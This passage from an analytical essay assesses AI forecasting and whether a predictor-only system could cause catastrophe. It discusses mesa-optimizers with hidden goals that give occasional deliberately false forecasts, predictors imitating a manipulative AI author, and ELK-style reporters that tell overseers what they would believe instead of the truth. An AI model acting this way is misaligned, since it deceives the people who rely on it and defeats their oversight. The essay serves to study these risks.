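The correlation exaggerates the problem, because each error partly reflects chance in the outcome. Two perfect forecasters who both give a coin toss 50% have errors with a correlation of 1, even though neither has made a mistake. But the models' Brier scores were about twice the Metaculus crowd's, and all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, so they clearly shared some avoidable mistakes. The models were also older and had no access to news. Today's forecasters can search, which would help if they found different evidence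 but make little difference if they all read the same articles.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' later forecasts, but no more than one would expect from people learning about the events. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens in an office where everyone starts by asking the same assistant.

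Combining different forecasters is a partial remedy. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different models became more accurate after reviewing each other's forecasts, while copies of the same model did not. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more to a group than a stronger one that repeats what the others know. An organization might therefore keep a human forecaster who is less accurate than its AI but makes different errors.

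Even a human adviser's advice may stop being independent of the AI's. Liu and Sinchaisri point out that advisers can often guess what a client's AI assistant will forecast. Suppose an adviser thinks a repair will cost $100,000, expects the assistant to estimate $130,000 and knows that the client will average the two. The adviser can say $70,000 so that the client ends up at $100,000, but a client who doesn't ask the assistant is left with $70,000. In the city manager experiment, a rule like this made people's final forecasts more accurate on average, but the advice no longer matched what the adviser believed.

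### What organizations have done with AI forecasts

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compared forecasts about American democracy from 568 political scientists, the Metaculus crowd, and AI systems from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. One question was whether at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. The political scientists' forecast, after a correction for their past pessimism, was 14%. The crowd's was 17%, and the AI systems' ranged from 26% to 42%.

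The AI systems' research was more useful than their probabilities. One question asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign by the end of 2026. The crowd gave this a 7% chance, while Preseen gave it 100% and FutureSearch 99%, because a recently retired vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress. FutureSearch also found that a company had received a large government contract after donating to a group linked to the president. The crowd had given this a 13% chance. Metaculus resolved both questions as Yes. It annulled a third question after the AI systems cited past mergers that exposed a fault in the question's wording.

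In four other cases, Bright Line Watch didn't accept the AI systems' reading of the evidence. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state would lose its existing law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the crowd gave 3%. So an AI forecast of nearly 100% was a good reason for a person to check the facts before relying on it. The probabilities themselves are harder to compare because Mantic made its forecasts on June 16, almost two months before the crowd's, according to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026).

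This is a documented effect on decisions, but the decisions were about how to settle forecasting questions. Evidence of larger effects is harder to find. Good Judgment says it uses AI to write questions and reports and always keeps people involved in client work, but its statement doesn't cover what the clients did. Trading systems turn forecasts directly into decisions, but the most striking profit figures are unaudited and come from the founders themselves. Retail companies use AI to forecast demand. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), which is about predicting which research findings will hold up, describes a large field experiment in which the benefit of human involvement in demand forecasts depended heavily on how uncertain demand was and how far ahead it was forecast.

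### What a probability leaves out

The town can't tell from a bare "8%" why a flood is likely or unlikely. If the forecaster explained that they had assumed a working pump upstream, an engineer who knew the pump was broken could correct the figure. According to *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, Dominic Cummings said that some of the most useful material he received as the British prime minister's chief adviser during the pandemic was explanations of what was going on, rather than forecasts. These explanations helped people think about their options. AI forecasters can supply pages of reasons, but those may not be the reasons that produced the number.

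The probability also leaves out how much the outcomes matter. If the chance of a flood is 8%, the barrier is worth building if a flood would cost more than 125. Two council members could agree on the forecast and disagree about the barrier because one of them values the old town center more.

It also doesn't generate options that nobody has thought of. Suppose someone proposes a warning system that costs 1 and halves the damage by giving people time to move their belongings. Even with no forecast, the expected loss falls from 8 to 5. The system is worth 3 a year, not much less than the 4.3 from the good forecaster. Evaluating it requires a different, causal forecast of how much damage the warnings would prevent.

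Someone still has to take responsibility for the choice. At a panel described in Harvard Kennedy School's *how should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said she wanted prediction to take her up to the point of decision, with human judgment and responsibility before anyone acted. The forecaster doesn't decide whether a 2% risk of flooding is acceptable. If the town doesn't build at 2% and then floods, the forecast may have been good, but residents will still want to know who accepted the risk.

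### Are accurate forecasts what institutions lack?

Alexander argues for using AI forecasts widely. He thinks they are not only cheap but may also be easier to accept. When a person gives a candidate an 11% chance, people often dismiss the number as falsely precise, but they expect such numbers from a machine. A well-known system could build a public reputation that few individual forecasters have, and anyone could cite its forecasts. He also argues that an AI system, unlike a trader in a prediction market, doesn't win money by exploiting the exact wording of a question, so users needn't treat it as an adversary. If the systems made some very good calls over the next several years, people might gradually learn to rely on them.

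He also has doubts, and his own behavior illustrates one of them. He asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, a goal that his political allies had put a lot of money and effort into. FutureSearch gave it 1% and Preseen 2.2%. He stayed hopeful, reasoning that the question was too different from those on which such systems had proved accurate. That could be an excuse, but continuing to pursue the treaty isn't necessarily a mistake. A campaign with a 1% chance can be worth funding if success would be valuable enough, and a donor should focus on how much the donation raises that chance.

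The opposing view is that accuracy was never the main problem. In *why forecasting fails decision makers*, the executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, who used to advise on policy at the British Treasury, argues that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. People building AI forecasting tools, including some in government, told him that users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. A percentage in a note may never reach the minister, because a private office or senior official is likely to send it back as too technical. He thinks numbers are most useful in meetings, when two people who have both said "likely" discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart.

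A former top-ranked forecaster makes a blunter case in *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He estimates that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and says he can't point to decisions that demonstrably improved as a result. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed some very important decisions but that many details were confidential. That may well be true, but outsiders can't use confidential successes to judge whether the money was well spent.

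The history of human forecasting supports the critics. Governments have known for about a decade how to find unusually accurate forecasters, yet according to the Swift Centre's director, the British government closed its internal forecasting market and US intelligence ended its own. More accuracy alone is unlikely to change this. But those forecasts were slow and covered few questions, so their failure is weaker evidence that officials won't use a system they can question privately, ten minutes before a meeting. It is weaker still for investors, heads of small charities and others who don't need anyone's approval, and they will probably benefit first.

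A randomized trial would be much better evidence than either side has. A researcher who joined the discussion of forecasting's funding knew of no such trial but was working on one. A foundation could give AI forecasts to a random half of its grant officers, then compare which projects the two groups funded and how those projects turned out. The trial would need a lot of grants, because if the forecasts changed one decision in twenty, they would change only about 50 of every 1,000 decisions made with them.

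## Whether a system that only predicts could cause a catastrophe

Even if it only answers questions, a very capable predictor might contribute to a catastrophe, such as a world war or people permanently losing control to AI systems. Someone could build an agent around it, or its published forecasts could influence events. Other arguments concern the goals it might acquire in training, the authors it might imitate, answers people cannot check, and the people who control it.

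### Goals inside the predictor

Developers select a predictor for its low errors and don't specify how it should work inside. This leaves room for the following argument:

1. Training keeps a network that predicts well, however the network does it.
2. The network may do it by searching for outputs that serve an objective of its own.
3. That objective may not be accuracy. Accurate forecasts may only be a means to it, for example because developers would alter a network that forecast badly.
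4. Once people rely on the network, it gives them a false answer that serves its objective and leads to a catastrophe.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good settings for a network. If training finds a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

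The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching the door in mazes where every door is red. A program that aims for doors and one that aims for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and a red box, the second program would skillfully find its way to the box. In a looser analogy, evolution selected people for leaving offspring, but people pursue pleasure and love, and many use contraception.

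The theory shows that a mesa-optimizer could arise but not how likely this is, and the paper that presented it described the conditions as very poorly understood. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) argues that a mesa-optimizer could also arise in a model trained to predict the next word, because a model that has to handle a great variety of inputs may do better by searching for a good answer than by memorizing one for each input.

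There is some evidence that language models plan ahead. A model writing rhyming verse, for instance, could choose the rhyme before it starts the line. Researchers had earlier found signs of such a plan at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested open models by replacing parts of their internal activity to see which parts affected the later text, and found that only Gemma-3-27B used a plan located at the line break. So prediction training can produce planning, at least in some models. But choosing a rhyme in advance is part of predicting verse well, and it is very weak evidence that a model has aims outside the text.

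The best objection is to premise 3, that the objective would be something other than accuracy. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that prediction is an unusually simple goal. Any network that predicts well must already contain a detailed model of the world. Given that model, "output the most likely next observation" takes little extra to specify, far less than "satisfy human preferences" does. Training favors a hidden goal mainly when it is much simpler than the intended goal, so a predictor should be less likely to acquire a hidden goal than a system trained to please people.

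Hubinger and colleagues also reply that a network with the goal of predicting needs a rule for which data it is predicting, such as everything that certain websites publish between certain dates. That rule could be complicated. A network with the goal of gaining power wouldn't need to store it, because it could work out what its developers expected whenever it had to answer. Hubinger and colleagues still consider prediction the easiest goal they know of to instill reliably. That seems right for a network trained only to predict, but it is less reassuring about a chatbot that developers later trained to complete tasks.

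A good forecasting record would not rule out a hidden goal. If a network gave a deliberately false forecast on one question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 questions would have about a 10% chance of including one. Even if it did, a false forecast of 5% for an event that then happened would look like bad luck. Researchers at Anthropic describe two opposing pictures of what lies behind a chatbot's helpful character. In one, an alien creature wears the character as a mask for its own reasons, and in the other, a simulation engine with no aims runs the character. The researchers are unsure how fully the character explains what the system does.

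A system could have a hidden goal even if it forecast no better than today's models. But to cause a catastrophe through its answers, it would have to recognize when people were relying on it and work out which false answer would have the desired effect. LawZero's experiments suggest that present models might be able to recognize when people are relying on them. Choosing the right false answer would require forecasting what it would cause over a long chain of events, and language models have so far done badly even at forecasting a strategy game. The full argument therefore applies to much more capable systems.

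### Predicting a dangerous author

A predictor could also be dangerous while working as its developers intended. To predict a document, a language model has to estimate what kind of author would write it, and the most likely author may be untrustworthy.

1. Given the start of a document, the model writes a likely continuation.
2. If the start promises work that people could hardly have produced, the likeliest author is an AI.
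3. That AI may be harmful and may write in order to manipulate its readers.
4. People trust the text and act on it.

In their 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The model continued that there was unfortunately no single solution, as a real article under that heading probably would. When they added the words "ARC Technical Report", naming a research organization, the model wrote the introduction to a report claiming to present a full solution. The added words changed which document was likely, without ensuring that the solution would work.

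Suppose someone asks a much stronger predictor for a full solution published within the next year. For illustration, suppose the predictor gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will publish such a document, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a harmful AI already exists in secret and will publish a convincing fake. Given that the document exists, it is ten times as likely to be the fake as the real solution, so the predictor will probably write the fake. If the person had asked for a modest result that people had a 50% chance of publishing, the chance that a harmful AI wrote it would be about 0.2%.

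The problem can arise even if the training data contains no writing by such an AI, as long as the predictor gives some probability that one exists. It should also grow as AI improves. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly the work of a person in 1990 and of a machine by 2022. The same is now true of some mathematical proofs. An AI author isn't necessarily harmful, but users lose the protection of a human author when they ask for something beyond human ability.

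One could object to premise 3 that a predictor can't write what a superintelligence would write unless it is superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues reply that nobody should trust a researcher with only human abilities who was doing their best to imitate a malicious superintelligence, and that hundreds of such people could be an existential risk. This is a convincing reason to distrust the text, but a less convincing reason to expect a catastrophe, because institutions already have some practice at checking work by capable people with bad intentions.

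Their main remedy is to add conditions to the question that make a human author, or at least a harmless one, more likely.

| Condition | Why it might help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the near future | A harmful AI has less time to appear | A huge advance in a short time is itself suspicious |
| Describe a world with few AIs, for example after a disaster has destroyed chip factories | People are more likely to have done the work | A harmful AI could have faked the evidence of the disaster |
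| Train on old data and ask about the past | Powerful AI was less likely then | The model loses recent knowledge |
| Say that developers have adopted a safer way to build AI | An AI author is more likely to be harmless | Someone has to know which way is safer |
| Divide the work into smaller, separate questions | People could plausibly have answered each one | Each question adds another chance of a harmful author |
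| Ask for less | The answer stays within human ability | Users give up superhuman results |

These conditions can reduce the risk only so far. If the predictor gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a harmful AI already exists and can fake any evidence, it will attribute any condition less likely than that to the AI. Using each answer as the start of the next question makes this worse, because a year's research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Asking separate questions avoids that problem, but if each answer had an independent 1% chance of having a harmful author, the chance that at least one of 100 answers did would be 63%. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that careful questions could safely obtain work as good as the best conceivable group of people could produce, but not much better.

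Most people use language models as chatbots, which developers have trained further to answer as a helpful assistant. This further training is a reason to doubt premise 1, since the model no longer simply continues documents. But according to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a chatbot still works by simulating how an "Assistant" character would respond, and further training only adjusts that character. So the character's behavior may depend on how the training documents describe AI.

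In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behavior. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. The models were small and the added documents were synthetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading systems. The experiment supports the idea that a model can imitate harmful AIs described in its training data, and suggests that adding documents about well-behaved AI is an inexpensive precaution.

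This argument requires almost no accuracy in predicting the future. The model only has to represent harmful AIs as a possibility and write persuasively, both of which present systems can do. The danger depends on the question, because a long technical plan leaves much more room for manipulation than a single probability does.

### Answers that people cannot check

People could ask the system whether its plan is really safe, but the answer helps only if training has taught the system to report the truth. Training may instead have taught it to report what people would believe.

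1. People use a predictor to choose among plans that are too complicated for them to follow.
2. Some of these plans look good in the predictor's forecast and are disastrous in reality.
3. To find out which, people train the system to answer questions, using cases where they know the right answer.
4. In those cases, telling the truth and saying what a person would believe earn the same score, so training may produce either.
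5. In a case that people can't judge, the system tells them what they would have believed, and they approve a disaster.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to explain the problem. The vault has a camera and many mechanisms for stopping thieves. A predictor takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. A program then searches for the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. But the camera would show the same picture whether the diamond was safe or a thief had replaced it with a fake.

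The search selects for mistakes, as it did with the useless cold remedies. If, out of a million plans, one keeps the diamond safe and ten only make it look safe, a program that picks at random among the plans that look safe has a 10 in 11 chance of choosing one that loses the diamond.

The predictor must somehow represent tampering with the camera to forecast what the camera will show afterward. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. Training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has computed, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

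| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly took it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it and tampered with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can supply correct answers for the first two rows, where the reporters agree, but not for the last row, because they don't know the answer themselves. Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse by favoring the human simulator. If the video fools people into mislabeling 10 of 1,000 cases, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990.

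More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend adding them, but a powerful enough search might find a plan that makes every camera show a false picture. They also think it would be dangerous to rely on adding sensors faster than the system could find ways around them.

Premise 4 is open to the objection that equal scores don't make both results equally likely. Honesty may be easier to learn, because the predictor has already worked out what happened, while a human simulator also needs a model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues agree that this is plausible at first sight. But they look for any conceivable case in which a training strategy fails, so their example shows that dishonesty is possible, not how likely it is.

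They reply that translation could be hard if the predictor describes the world very differently from people. It might record what is at every point in space and have no single item for "the diamond". *Core assumptions of ELK* goes further and argues that the problem can be solved only if the predictor's concepts overlap with human ones. Without overlap, there might be no natural difference between the two reporters.

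Simple fixes have also failed in theory. A direct translator's answers vary more than a human simulator's, because they change if the diamond has been secretly stolen. Developers could therefore reward variable answers, but Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* notes that a dishonest reporter could earn this reward by adding randomness.

Ordinary forecasting has a milder version of the problem. Questions resolve according to official records, so a forecaster learns to predict the records. If a health agency searched for the policy with the fewest recorded colds, the best-scoring policy might be to stop recording them. People could easily catch that, but they might miss a policy that discouraged patients from seeing a doctor.

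This argument assumes accuracy far beyond that of present systems. The predictor would have to foresee the detailed results of plans that no person could follow, accurately enough that people would hand over important decisions to it. The argument's weaker premise, that training on human judgments can reward a system for saying what people believe rather than what is true, already applies to chatbots. An ordinary forecast of whether a vaccine will pass its trial is much safer, because no program has searched through millions of plans for one that looks good.

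### Misuse and concentration of power

An honest and accurate forecaster could still do great harm by serving the wrong people. Bostrom made this point about oracles in general, and it can be set out as an argument about forecasts:

1. One state or company obtains much better forecasts than its rivals.
2. The forecasts give it a large advantage in war, markets or politics.
3. It uses that advantage to dominate others, or uses the forecasts to find plans that harm them.
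4. Its rivals can't catch up or protect themselves in time.

*Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that wants better forecasting tools, warns that these tools could also help people find plans that benefit them at everyone else's expense. If forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing, the richest users could afford the best forecasts and use them to outmaneuver the rest. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* similarly warns that unequal access to AI analysis could give some people a knowledge advantage over others. It also describes a military and intelligence advantage large enough to neutralize rivals' defenses and deterrents, though gaining one would take much more than forecasts.

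A small advantage matters more when its owner can use it often. Suppose a trader wins 55% of bets at even odds and stakes a tenth of its current money each time. After 1,000 bets, it will typically have about 150 times its starting money. Real markets limit this growth because large bets move prices. A government rarely decides whether to start a war, so the same advantage has less chance to accumulate in those decisions.

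The main objection to premise 2 is that forecasts can't be good enough to give such an advantage. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner 2026) argues that gaps in the data and the way AI reasons will leave intelligence agencies open to surprise. The limits on any forecaster's accuracy support this. But a state can gain an advantage from imperfect foresight if it is better than its rivals', and a company in a market needs even less. The objection is therefore strong against the idea of an all-knowing state but weaker against a gradual concentration of wealth.

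The argument assumes that some forecasters are much more accurate than others, rather than that any of them reaches a particular level of accuracy. No such gap is visible in public, where hobbyists compete with companies and general models are only months behind specialized ones. A government that combined a good forecaster with secret intelligence could be further ahead, and public tournaments wouldn't reveal it. Forethought also expects people with private information to keep a big advantage in analyzing what others are doing.

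In reply to premise 4, Forethought proposes making the tools widely available. If many people have similar analyses, it is harder to exploit others' ignorance or mislead them about events. Better foresight could also help societies notice when people are slowly losing control. Wide access also gives the tools to people with harmful plans, however. Forethought thinks the benefits are greater, but says this judgment is worth revisiting. The case for wide access seems stronger when the threat is a dominant state, whose rivals could use the forecasts to prepare, than when it is a small group whose plan nobody else has thought to ask about.

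Forecasts could also reduce the risk of catastrophe directly. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends speeding up AI forecasting systems for this reason. It notes that one group can often develop a useful tool alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require agreement among many. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, proposes a platform that would simulate international tensions thousands of times to find ways a conflict might break out. The platform would be expensive, but building it with allies could spread the cost and the risks, and would also give more than one government access to the warnings.

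Even a good system has difficulty warning of rare events. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and the system raises an alarm before 90% of attacks and in 5% of years without one. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is only about 15%, which is high enough to justify more intelligence work and a call to the other government, but not a first strike.
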